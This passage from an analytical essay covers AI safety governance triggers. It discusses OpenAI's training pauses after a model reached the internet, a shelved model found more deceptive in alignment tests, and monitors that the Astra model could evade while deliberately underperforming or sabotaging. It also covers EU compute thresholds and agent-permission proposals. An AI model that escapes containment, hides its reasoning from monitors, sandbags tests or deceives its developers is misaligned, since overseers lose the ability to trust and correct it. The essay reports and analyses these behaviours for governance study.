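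OpenAI concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, in the words of its framework. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had criticised that phrase when the company adopted it, because it doesn't specify how much protection is enough. People outside the company therefore can't use it to judge whether an 8.5% failure rate is acceptable, which depends on how well the other layers work and how many people are trying to get through them.

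### The second pause

On 20 September, a model in an OpenAI training run reached the public internet, and the company stopped the run. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that its "safety case" relied on the assumptions that the model could not get online and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that an activity is safe enough. Because the first assumption was false, the argument no longer supported the run.

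This is a promising kind of trigger because OpenAI only had to compare what happened with what it had written beforehand. It did not have to measure how capable the model was or decide whether the incident had caused serious harm. However, OpenAI did not describe any rule that made the stop automatic.

The wider pause was clearly a decision, since OpenAI wrote that it had "subsequently decided" to stop all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. Condon puts this decision on 25 September or soon after. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, dates the pause from 20 September, so its official length of eleven days includes about five in which the company had stopped only the affected run. The other runs shared the weakness in OpenAI's controls, which was a reason to stop them on the first day too.

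OpenAI widened the halt a few hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites over the summer. Publicity may have influenced the timing, or the investigation may have taken five days to show how far the problem extended. OpenAI mentioned only the security gap in its explanation.

The conditions for ending this pause were more specific than those in August. OpenAI had to confirm that it had fixed the gap and then have a red team attack the system again. It also promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". Engineers can check whether the gap is fixed, but the promise does not specify who has to be confident. The pause ended on 1 October, less than a week after it became general. OpenAI expected to have to "hit pause" again.

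### A model that failed its tests

While the second pause was still in force, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October (Reuters, 28 September 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal had reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

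OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 because of how the model behaved in testing. The capability thresholds were not the reason, since GPT-6 Astra was already on sale with a Critical rating. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company had introduced an alignment test with GPT-6 Astra that a model must pass before staff can use it. It is unclear whether GPT-6.1 missed a score fixed in advance or whether staff made an overall judgement.

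OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, as Mowshowitz noted at the time. It is unclear whether this was a corrected version of the shelved model or a separate one. Shelving a model is less of a ratchet than it seems, because the developer can test a successor and carry on its business without ever lifting the restriction on the failed model. A reactor owner, by contrast, has to get the same reactor running again. But an AI company with many candidates can keep testing until one passes. If a test misses a dangerous model 10% of the time and the results are independent, there is a 41% chance that at least one of five dangerous candidates will pass.

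### New rules for stopping

In August, OpenAI also described a procedure for pausing a single job. Software monitors models while they train or take tests, and OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the software detecting worrying activity. If the model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the alert goes to the safety, security and research teams, who have another 30 minutes to prove that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the job.

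The second half hour is the important part because a pause is the default. Staff do not have to prove that something is wrong before they stop a run, and a colleague who wants to continue cannot keep it going by prolonging the discussion. This is weaker than an automatic trip, though, because OpenAI "aims" to send the alert on time and people still have to carry out the pause.

Pausing training requires a working way to stop the job. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the kill switch failed in the September incident. On 9 November, OpenAI announced Control Room, a system for tracking and stopping AI jobs, on its *Safety* news page. Nine days later, it wrote that it could halt the output of a research job within 35 seconds of an order.

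Halting faster helps less if the decision to halt is slow. Under the August procedure, up to an hour could pass between detection and the order to pause, and a 35-second halt would add only about 1% to that. The more important change is that a training job now stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the November rules. This is the closest OpenAI has come to a reactor trip, and it covers the kind of event that managers took five days to respond to fully in September.

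Frequent false alarms could delay jobs substantially. Suppose staff fail to clear one alert in ten within half an hour, and each resulting pause lasts four hours. With one false alert for every 24 hours of running time, a job loses less than 2% of its time. With one every hour, it loses 29%. OpenAI has a strong incentive to reduce false alerts, as reactor owners did with unnecessary trips, but it could do so by improving the monitors or by making them less sensitive. The August post does not specify what staff must establish before they restart a paused job, so they could also restart it too hastily.

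A missed alarm is the greater danger. OpenAI's monitors rely partly on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working, and the company admitted that Astra was harder to monitor this way than GPT-5.6 Sol. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests, and sometimes commit sabotage, without being detected. OpenAI found that when nobody told Astra to break security rules, it did so less often than its predecessor. But if models keep getting better at hiding their reasoning, a rule that pauses a job after an alert will provide less and less protection.

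A version of the same mechanism applies to customers. When the monitor interrupts a task in ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, it may prompt the user to review the action before Astra continues, so the person who wants the task finished can lift the restriction. For software that connects to Astra directly, the task just stops.

### Safety cases and reviews

OpenAI has also made it harder for work to start or spread. On 28 September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, these would be full safety cases like those in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

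By November, a model needed one review before it moved from research to staff use and another before public release. Safety cases had become part of that process. Such reviews stop work at each stage until someone makes an adequate argument for continuing, whereas the usual capability threshold lets work continue until someone finds a danger.

OpenAI had a safety case for the run in the September incident. The case was wrong, but because it stated its assumptions, the failure was easy to recognise. A general statement that the risk was acceptable would have been harder to contradict.

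### Rewriting the framework during a pause

On 18 August, with the largest run still on hold, OpenAI announced that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) interpreted this as an admission that the framework was outdated. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, the company's reason was that much of the framework dates from 2023, when these risks were still theoretical.

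That explanation is incomplete, since OpenAI had rewritten the document in April 2025. The 2025 text provides a better defence. It contains no detailed safeguards for Critical models, and in it OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. A revision was therefore overdue, and nobody could reasonably accuse the company of inventing the need for one in August.

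But OpenAI did not keep to that order. On 18 August it was still promising the update. Two weeks later it declared Astra Critical, quoting the same definition as before, and at the end of September it was still working on a framework for its new training practices. The company therefore had to decide what a Critical model required while it had one ready to sell, which a rule written in advance is supposed to prevent.

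Most of the changes OpenAI described in August and September made its rules stricter, which makes their timing less suspicious. OpenAI added monitoring, demanded more evidence of alignment and extended its requirements to more of the training process. In practice, though, it had already replaced its commitment to halt development with a narrower rule, under which work that meets the new standards continues and the rest waits. This may well be more sensible, but if the next version of the rules adopts it, OpenAI will have given up its only written commitment to stop work on a model altogether, and it should say so plainly.

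OpenAI can revise the parts of its Preparedness Framework that go beyond the law without any outsider's agreement. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate legal compliance document from May 2026, describes the Preparedness Framework as the company's own approach, which it will "continue to use and evolve". Congress revised its budget rules in much the same way, but by public vote.

### The cost of pausing

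OpenAI wrote that its new security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no figure for the pauses. It estimated that monitoring a model adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run it. OpenAI also monitors customers' use of Astra with tools, so monitoring takes more computing power as sales grow. In September, the company stopped accepting new customers for its $200 ChatGPT plan because it was short of computing power, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*.

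Axios reports in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that the limits on Astra also block agencies and businesses from legitimate work to find and repair their own security flaws. OpenAI expected the restrictions to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wants, and planned to widen access for defenders later.

The pauses were short. Between 18 August and 18 November, OpenAI paused its most demanding training for at least 16 days, or 21 if the second pause is counted from 20 September. That is around a fifth of the period, which would be a lot for a permanent arrangement but is not for a response to two security failures in one summer. OpenAI released Astra less than four weeks after first announcing that it might be Critical. So far there is little sign of a ratchet that keeps training on hold.

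Critics doubt that the pauses were significant. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) points out that OpenAI and Anthropic were both slowing some work but "neither is stopping", and that the leading companies had settled on the milder word "pacing". Anthropic told Axios that its own guardrails prevent the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause. This claim is also good advertising, as is a warning that a model is dangerously good at hacking, because customers learn from it how capable the model is. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) asks whether the companies' financial ambitions will override their concerns.

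The shelving of GPT-6.1 is harder to dismiss as publicity, because OpenAI gave up a launch and had to admit that its model had behaved badly. The second pause is also hard to explain that way, because it covered all training of the company's most capable models while competitors were free to continue.

OpenAI wants to address the competitive problem by having every developer follow the same rules. At a staff meeting in September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed a voluntary pause that rival companies would join, although Siddiqui doubted that they would agree. By December, the company was proposing shared thresholds that a developer could pass only after showing that its safeguards were adequate. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a summary of the proposal, reports that OpenAI wants the first check to be how well people can monitor a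 model. The company has not yet suggested where to set the threshold or how a developer would pass. A strict threshold might have held back GPT-6 Astra, which was harder to monitor than the model it replaced.

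## The EU compute threshold and laws on published safety frameworks

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, contains a trigger that companies cannot change, unlike the ones Anthropic and OpenAI wrote for themselves. A company that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic) automatically takes on extra legal duties. It has to persuade the European Commission, the EU's executive, to release it from them. Under separate rules in California, New York and the EU, a company can still weaken the promises in its own safety framework, but it has to disclose the change.

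### Crossing the line

The extra duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the abilities of the most advanced models. The European Commission's *Article 51*, an official online edition of the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, puts a model in this class if it has "high impact capabilities". The law presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must then test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from cyberattacks. The model can stay on sale, so the restriction is much lighter than a reactor trip or a training pause.

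The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the compute threshold or of learning that it will. Because companies reserve computing power long before they use it, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) call for them to estimate the total before the main training run begins, and to keep monitoring it if the estimate is below the threshold. The guidelines do not bind companies, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

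An AI provider's duties start when its model meets the condition, with no need for an official finding. By contrast, Detroit moved into a stricter pollution class only when the EPA confirmed, a year late, that the area had missed a deadline.

A provider can argue in its notification that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The burden of proof is on the provider, which should supply test results or forecasts of them. Good safeguards are not a valid argument, because the Commission considers that a model with safeguards still poses risks that need continued assessment. The duties for systemic-risk models continue to apply while the Commission decides. If the Commission intends to reject the arguments, it must show the provider a draft decision and let it respond. If it accepts them, the duties end when it informs the provider, but the provider must notify the Commission again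 if the facts change substantially.

High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models, and the European Commission does not treat this level as fixed. It also considers how far a model exceeds the compute threshold. A company whose model took 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train, when the leading models take a hundred times as many, would therefore seem to have a good case that its model lacks such capabilities. This flexibility makes up for some of the false alarms that a fixed threshold produces as training runs grow.

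Article 52 provides for these arguments only at the time of notification, and sets out no way to reopen the question once a leading model of 2025 has become an ordinary one. The number of operations used to train a model never decreases, so there is no obvious way for the presumption to end. This probably matters little in practice, since developers replace their models so often.

### Designation by the Commission

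The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts. This is a separate procedure with its own process for removing the designation.

| | Presumption | Designation |
|---|---|---|
| What starts it | More than 10²⁵ training operations | The Commission's judgement of the model's capabilities or impact |
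| When the duties begin | When the model meets the condition | When the Commission informs the provider |
| How a provider can get out | Arguments sent with the notification | A request for reassessment after at least six months |

A request for reassessment must contain "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. The Commission must take the request into account but does not have to reassess the model. If it reassesses the model and keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. A provider that thinks the Commission was wrong from the beginning would have to go to court.

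The wait prevents a company from filing the same request every week, but the requirement to give new reasons already prevents most such repeats. A provider that obtains decisive evidence after one month must still wait five more months, and nobody learns anything from the delay. Those five months are hard to justify under the reasoning about option value.

The Commission can also designate a model when its provider failed to give the required notification. In that case the duties apply from when the model met the condition, and the Commission can fine the provider. Failing to notify therefore doesn't postpone the obligations, although it may take longer for anyone to notice that they apply.

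### A worked example

For many language models, a good approximation of the training compute is

C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and D is the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. The 6 comes from about two operations per parameter when the model processes a token and about four more when the training algorithm works out how to adjust the parameters.

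Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 8 trillion tokens takes 9.6 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the 10²⁵ threshold. Using 9 trillion tokens instead raises the total to 1.08 × 10²⁵, so the presumption of systemic risk applies, although the two models would be almost equally capable.

The formula is for dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. A model with a trillion parameters that uses only 50 billion of them on each token would need to train on about 33 trillion tokens to reach the threshold.

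A company can also calculate compute from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the running time, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that speed used. Suppose it runs 4,000 Nvidia H100 chips at half their peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second each. A 58-day run comes to 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations and a 59-day run to 1.01 × 10²⁵. If the company estimates that it used 45% of peak speed instead of 50%, the figure for the 59-day run falls to 9.1 × 10²⁴.

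Under the guidelines, an estimate only has to be accurate to within 30% in the provider's best judgement, and the provider must document its assumptions. A company could honestly report 9.6 × 10²⁴ for a model that took 1.2 × 10²⁵. A company that wanted to stay below the threshold could choose the assumptions that lowered its estimate, and outsiders rarely know how many chips it used or for how long.

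### Where the measure is weak

The Commission has closed some loopholes. A company must count the computing power it uses to generate private training data, including data it discards. If it merges existing models, it must count the training of all of them. Low-precision arithmetic counts the same as any other, although it takes fewer resources. Later training by the same provider counts towards the same model, so a company cannot restart the count by calling a stage of development a new product.

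Distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger "parent" model, remains a large gap because the parent's training does not count toward the smaller model's total. Suppose a company trains a parent with a trillion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 9 × 10²⁵ operations, nine times the threshold. The company then trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens, one trillion of which the parent generated.

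| | Operations | Does it count? |
|---|---|---|
| Training the parent | 9 × 10²⁵ | No |
| Having the parent write a trillion tokens | 2 × 10²⁴ | Yes, if the data stays private |
| Training the smaller model | 3 × 10²⁴ | Yes |

The smaller model's total is 5 × 10²⁴, half the threshold, even though part of its ability comes from a model far above the threshold. If the parent model had generated all 5 trillion tokens, the total would be 1.3 × 10²⁵ and the presumption would apply. But the guidelines exclude compute used to generate publicly accessible data. The company could therefore reduce the total to 3 × 10²⁴ by publishing the data, though few companies would want to give their competitors that much training material.

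If the company never sells the parent model, the law may not cover that model either, because the law's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market.

A second gap is that the law counts computation used to improve a model before deployment, but not computation used when the model runs. Many current models get better results by reasoning for longer or making several attempts at a task. A customer who runs a hundred attempts and keeps the best one may get much more out of the same model without changing its training total. Ability is harder to measure than compute partly because an evaluator would have to decide how much of this extra computation to allow in testing.

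The third problem is that the number's meaning changes over time. The Dow's 250-point trigger became stricter by accident as share prices rose, and a fixed compute line likewise covers more models as companies train larger ones. Better algorithms have the opposite effect. Anthropic's policy has a worked example in which algorithms improve threefold in a normal year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations to produce this year would take 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years and 3.7 × 10²⁴ in three, which is below the line. The threshold can therefore be too strict for large, unremarkable models and too lenient for small, efficient ones.

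The threshold is still useful. A company can estimate compute before training starts, but it can test a capability only once a model exists. A model also cannot avoid the trigger by deliberately doing badly on a test. The Commission can correct the threshold's errors by granting exceptions to models above it and designating models below it. That takes staff, though, and they receive no notification about models below the threshold.

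### Who can move the line

The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, can block. It can also add benchmarks and other indicators. The law requires it to make these changes when necessary for the thresholds to keep up with better algorithms and hardware. Raising the threshold to 10²⁶ would remove the presumption for every model between the current threshold and the new one, without anyone reviewing each model.

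The compute threshold was still 10²⁵ in the Act's text of 27 July 2026. That text includes the changes made by the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which simplified other parts of the Act. It shows no amendment to Articles 51 or 52. The same regulation postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products. EU legislators were therefore willing to loosen the Act in 2026 but did not change the compute threshold.

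Officials have been looking at alternatives. The Commission's research service, the JRC (2025), assembled a pool of experts whose work includes a report on compute thresholds and a framework for categorising models. The Commission also uses a lower threshold, 10²³, to identify general-purpose models. Its explanation of that threshold describes compute as "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". The Commission considers compute the most suitable approach for now but says it may use benchmarks later.

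*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter from several campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. They want the EU to be able to check what companies declare about themselves, including their compute figures, because the most demanding duties depend on those declarations. Verification seems more urgent than choosing a better number than 10²⁵, because a company that can misreport its compute under the current threshold can also misreport under a new one.

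### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, though models on the market before that date have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not enforce the duties for the first year. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced the start of enforcement by its AI Office and a confidential channel for whistleblowers. The Commission can now demand information, evaluate models, require safeguards, order a recall and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Refusing a request for information is itself grounds for a fine, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

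The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). On 11 September, when a journalist asked about the incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman replied that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened, how they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

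The AI Office has only about 40 people in its AI safety unit, according to a New York Times article summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. The article also calls the attack on Hugging Face in July a murky case, because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. But the Commission's guidelines treat the main training run as the start of a model's life and require providers to manage systemic risks from then on. So if OpenAI later sold the same model in the EU, the Commission could argue that the July test was covered, though a court might disagree.

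The automatic part of the law therefore imposes paperwork, testing and security requirements. But taking a model off the market requires a new decision by the Commission, which was still gathering information in late November.

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). An executive order that June called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing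 Framework* (November 2026). There seems to be no published trigger for the withdrawal and no published test for ending it. Both the tightening and the loosening were discretionary. The restriction lasted only 19 days, so it was not a ratchet, but other developers could not learn from it what would trigger a withdrawal or what would end one.

### Rules about rewriting

California's SB 53, enacted on 29 September 2025 according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), regulates companies' promises about their own conduct. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), it covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure. The main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million, who must write, publish and comply with a safety framework.

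The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a "material modification", *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* (Public.Law) gives it 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The law firm ZwillGen notes that the law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks or about compliance with the framework. Each violation can bring a civil penalty of up to $1 million.

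The law sets no minimum standard for what the framework promises. According to a California Legislature analysis, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures" and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. A company can therefore replace a promise to stop with a promise to write a report, as long as it publishes the change and gives a reason.

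Anthropic missed its own testing deadline by three days and later extended the testing interval from three months to six. If the interval had been part of a framework under SB 53, the delay could have been a violation, but the extension would have been legal. A company that expects to miss a commitment therefore has a reason to rewrite it first. It also has a reason to promise less from the start, since a vague framework is harder to violate.

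The disclosure can also come too late to matter. Anthropic narrowed its security standard on 14 May 2025, eight days before releasing the model it applied to. Anthropic published the change at once, but a 30-day limit would have allowed it to wait until 13 June, three weeks after the release. SB 53 gives the public no chance to comment beforehand, and the company is the first to judge whether a change is material.

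New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will also require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Developers must report critical safety incidents to the authorities within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in most cases in California. New York modelled its final text closely on California's, so a company that rewrites its framework should have much the same duty to publish and explain the change. Neither state's law requires the new version to be as strict as the old one.

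### OpenAI's two frameworks

A company can also keep its strongest commitments out of the document that the law covers. OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework in May to comply with California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. Its older Preparedness Framework, which contains the commitment to halt development of a Critical model, is not OpenAI's official framework under California law.

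The two documents describe similar dangers. The highest of the compliance document's three levels for cyberattacks closely resembles the Preparedness Framework's Critical threshold. The compliance document also covers smaller catastrophes, starting at 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, while the Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of deaths. But the compliance document's closest equivalent to a halt is a promise not to deploy a model if the remaining risk is too high. No capability level by itself stops development or internal use, which may continue when the risk is acceptable.

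In its compliance document, OpenAI commits to publishing any material change to that document, with its reasons, within 30 days and presenting both to two boards. It makes no such commitment there for its Preparedness Framework, which it was rewriting in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI may well explain those changes anyway, and false statements about how it manages catastrophic risk would still be illegal. But the duty to disclose changes does not clearly cover the most relevant promise, which is in the Preparedness Framework.

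One reasonable defence of having two documents is that companies would stop publishing ambitious goals if all of them became legally binding. Karnofsky made a similar argument about Anthropic's pause. The drawback is that customers and politicians may assume both documents are legally binding, when the law only requires the company to follow one.

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models is voluntary, but signing it is a convenient way for a provider to show that it complies with the AI Act. Signatories with the most advanced models must give the AI Office their full safety framework and any updates within five working days of approving them, with a record of what changed and why. This disclosure is faster than California's and goes to an agency that can demand more information, but the public may see only a summary and so may learn less than it does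 in California.

Under OpenAI's document, the company also records why it considers each model's remaining risk acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might fail. If it has reasonable grounds to believe that something, such as further training or a serious incident, has seriously undermined the reasoning, it carries out a new risk assessment and updates its report to the regulator. This resembles the written assumption that led OpenAI to stop a training run in September, but here the consequence is a new risk assessment.

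The more important difference from the American laws is that the AI Act has requirements of its own. A provider that weakens its framework must still assess and reduce systemic risks, and the Commission can order safeguards if it considers the new version inadequate. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue can also be fined up to 3% of that, or $300 million, compared with $1 million for a violation in California. Whether this prevents companies from weakening their frameworks depends on how closely the AI Office reads the updates. The small safety unit that reads them also has to evaluate models and investigate incidents.

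## AI agents whose permissions shrink automatically

The European Commission can order a company to withdraw a model, but that would affect every customer, including those whose systems work well. Other proposals restrict one deployed system at a time. Most of them concern AI agents, which act on their own by running code, moving money or controlling a robot. Under these proposals, an agent starts with certain permissions and automatically loses some when its behaviour or surroundings change.

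The most detailed proposal is *ARC-2*, by Tord Johan Eide and Einar Holt of Wybe Labs, a company that develops governance tools for autonomous systems. Under *ARC-2*, a robot's permissions shrink automatically when it drifts too far from the condition in which it passed its tests, and only people can restore or extend them.

### Measuring drift

Before a robot starts work, assessors certify a baseline, B, the range of conditions they have found acceptable. It covers the robot's AI model, its scores for abilities such as awareness of its surroundings, its performance at work, and the environment in which they tested it. If S(t) is the robot's condition at time t, its drift is the distance to the nearest point b in the baseline:

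Δ(t) = inf ‖S(t) − b‖, over all b in B.

Drift is how far a score falls outside its baseline range, and it triggers a response only when it exceeds a tolerance margin. If the baseline for noticing people is a score between 0.80 and 1, with a margin of 0.05, a score of 0.78 is a drift of 0.02 and has no consequence. A score of 0.70 is a drift of 0.10 and triggers a response.

A real robot has many such scores in different units, and Eide and Holt admit nobody can yet combine them into one exact distance. They expect operators to continuously watch indirect signals, such as sensor logs, and repeat the full tests only when those signals look bad. The response depends on what has gone wrong.

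| Trigger | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of a hard safety limit | A collision, or too much force | Immediate move to a safe state |
| Extreme fall in one ability | The robot can no longer recognise people | Narrower permissions and a full retest |
| Large, rapid decline in several systems together | Vision and planning worsen at the same time | The same, then suspension or revocation if the problem persists |
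| High combined risk score | Several small deviations | Closer monitoring, more supervision or a smaller range of tasks |

Serious declines are rare, so many alarms will be false however the designers combine the signals. Eide and Holt therefore pair unreliable triggers with responses that do little harm if the alarm is false, in line with the hurricane calculation.

They treat gradual changes in the environment differently. If a hospital ward becomes much busier than the one in the tests, the baseline no longer shows whether the robot is safe there. They would then recertify the robot or redefine where it may work, but not narrow its permissions. This seems too lenient, because the robot keeps its authority based on tests that no longer apply.

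In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026), an agent can lose permissions when the evidence for its safety stops applying, even if the agent has not changed. For example, a trading agent tested in normal markets might need human approval for each trade during a severe disruption. To handle actions approved just before a restriction, the software numbers each version of an agent's permissions. An order approved under version 41 needs fresh approval if version 42 takes effect while the order is still in the queue.

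### A robot lifting a patient

Eide and Holt's example of a dangerous restriction is a robot moving a patient from a bed to a wheelchair. Suppose the robot's ability to recognise people collapses halfway through. It should no longer work alone, but stopping at once could injure the patient. The protocol therefore withdraws the robot's authority immediately and brings the movement to an end in stages:

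1. The robot loses its full permissions and switches to a restricted fallback mode.
2. It slows down and does only what it must to reach a safe position.
3. It returns the patient to a supported position.
4. It asks a qualified person to take over and gives the reason.
5. If nobody takes over within a set time, it makes a controlled stop.

The robot's permit must specify beforehand who is qualified, how long the robot may wait, and what it does if nobody is available.

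A breach of a hard safety limit may instead require an emergency stop, which cuts the power whatever the robot is doing. If the robot uses too much force in the middle of a lift, an emergency stop may be required, but losing power may itself hurt the patient. Eide and Holt say that designers must weigh the risk of stopping against the risk of continuing, but they do not work through this case.

Once the patient is safe, the robot stays restricted even if its scores recover. It first works in "shadow mode", where it plans its actions but a person must confirm any consequential ones before they happen. It then undergoes a trial under full human supervision, limited to a set period and a set list of tasks. Auditors then review the record of its drift, the cause of the failure and the repair before anyone restores its permissions. If the robot's authorisation was revoked rather than suspended,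 it must also pass the full certification again.

These conditions resemble the reviews that American reactors have needed since Salem before they can restart. But *ARC-2* does not specify how the manufacturer and the hospital would divide responsibility for the decision. It also sets no durations for the stages, and how long each restriction lasts largely determines whether restrictions pile up.

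A robot that does better than its baseline does not gain permissions automatically. A long run of good results without an accident only makes it eligible for human review, because its scores may have risen for the wrong reasons, such as easier tasks or gaming the metric.

### When the worst reading sets the limit

Eide and Holt want a robot's permissions to reflect its worst performance, since an average can hide a serious failure. A robot that averages 0.85 but once fell to 0.20 in a particular setting poses a different risk from one that always scores 0.60. They point out that the simplest rule, keeping the lowest score ever recorded as a permanent limit, would disable any robot that stayed in service long enough, however safe, because sensors sometimes give false readings.

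Suppose a robot takes one reading a day and 1 in 1,000 is falsely low. The chance of at least one false reading is 31% after a year and 84% after five years. The limit also keeps falling. If false readings are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the lowest averages about 0.5 after one, 0.2 after four and 0.1 after nine. Good readings can't raise the limit again, so the robot's authority falls towards zero.

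The first proposed remedy is to confirm a reading before it takes effect. A single low score goes into quarantine and counts only if another reading agrees with it or a check rules out measurement error. If errors are independent, the chance that a false reading takes effect within five years falls from 84% to about 0.2%. But a badly calibrated sensor will probably be wrong again. If a fifth of false readings repeat, the chance is still 31%, so a different sensor would be a better check than a second reading from the same one.

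Confirmation also delays the response to a real failure. After Salem, the NRC's staff wanted one failed test to be enough to rule out a trip mechanism, but there the failure was not in doubt, whereas a robot's low score may be a mistake. *ARC-2* requires an immediate restriction after an extreme fall in one ability, but does not make clear whether that fall must also be confirmed. It would be sensible to restrict the robot at once and keep the restriction only if a second reading confirms the first.

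The second remedy is to set a new baseline when a robot passes recertification. Its old limit lapses, but the original readings stay in a permanent log. The new tests must cover any confirmed failure that led to the recertification, so a robot that failed in a crowded corridor would have to show that it can now handle one.

The recovery stages are the third remedy. Eide and Holt's practical reason for them is that operators who know any suspension is permanent have an incentive to avoid detection instead of correcting the problem. Karnofsky made a similar argument about Anthropic's promise to pause, and the gaps in American air-quality records suggest that the concern is realistic.

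Nobody has tested the framework on real or simulated robots, and Eide and Holt call this their most important gap. They also give no false-alarm rates and propose no values for the thresholds.

### Other rules for loosening

Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, propose a rule that forbids a system to relax its own limits. Their software, RiskGate, watches an agent for changes in behaviour and has four thresholds for intervening, where a lower threshold is stricter. If u is the current set of thresholds, its automatic controller may choose only from

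{u′ : u′ ≤ u} ∪ {STOP}.

The controller can leave each threshold alone, lower it, or shut the agent down. If the thresholds are already as strict as they can be and the agent is still at the edge of its safe range, the controller shuts the agent down. Marín and Chaudhary prove that the controller always has a permitted move, but they call this result deliberately weak because stopping is always permitted.

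Marín and Chaudhary assume that people can easily undo an unnecessary restriction but cannot undo the harm from a missed danger. The rule makes sense if that is true and if someone is available to lift unnecessary restrictions, since they acknowledge that the controller cannot correct excessive restriction itself. They also describe how such restriction can reinforce itself. When the software has little data about a group of customers, it sets strict thresholds and blocks more of their requests. It then treats those blocks as further anomalies, which keeps the thresholds strict.

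A separate part of RiskGate partly gets around the rule. It learns which thresholds work best and can slowly reduce restrictions without a person. It scores a correct block at +1.5, a correct approval at +0.5, a missed problem at −1 and a false alarm at −2. If p is the chance of a problem, the average scores are:

Block: 1.5p − 2(1 − p)

Allow: −p + 0.5(1 − p)

Blocking scores higher only when p is above 50%. Marín and Chaudhary describe these weights as conservative, but the weights penalize a false alarm as much as a missed problem. That might suit small card payments but would be far too lenient for anything like the hurricane example. Marín and Chaudhary also have not measured RiskGate's false-alarm rate.

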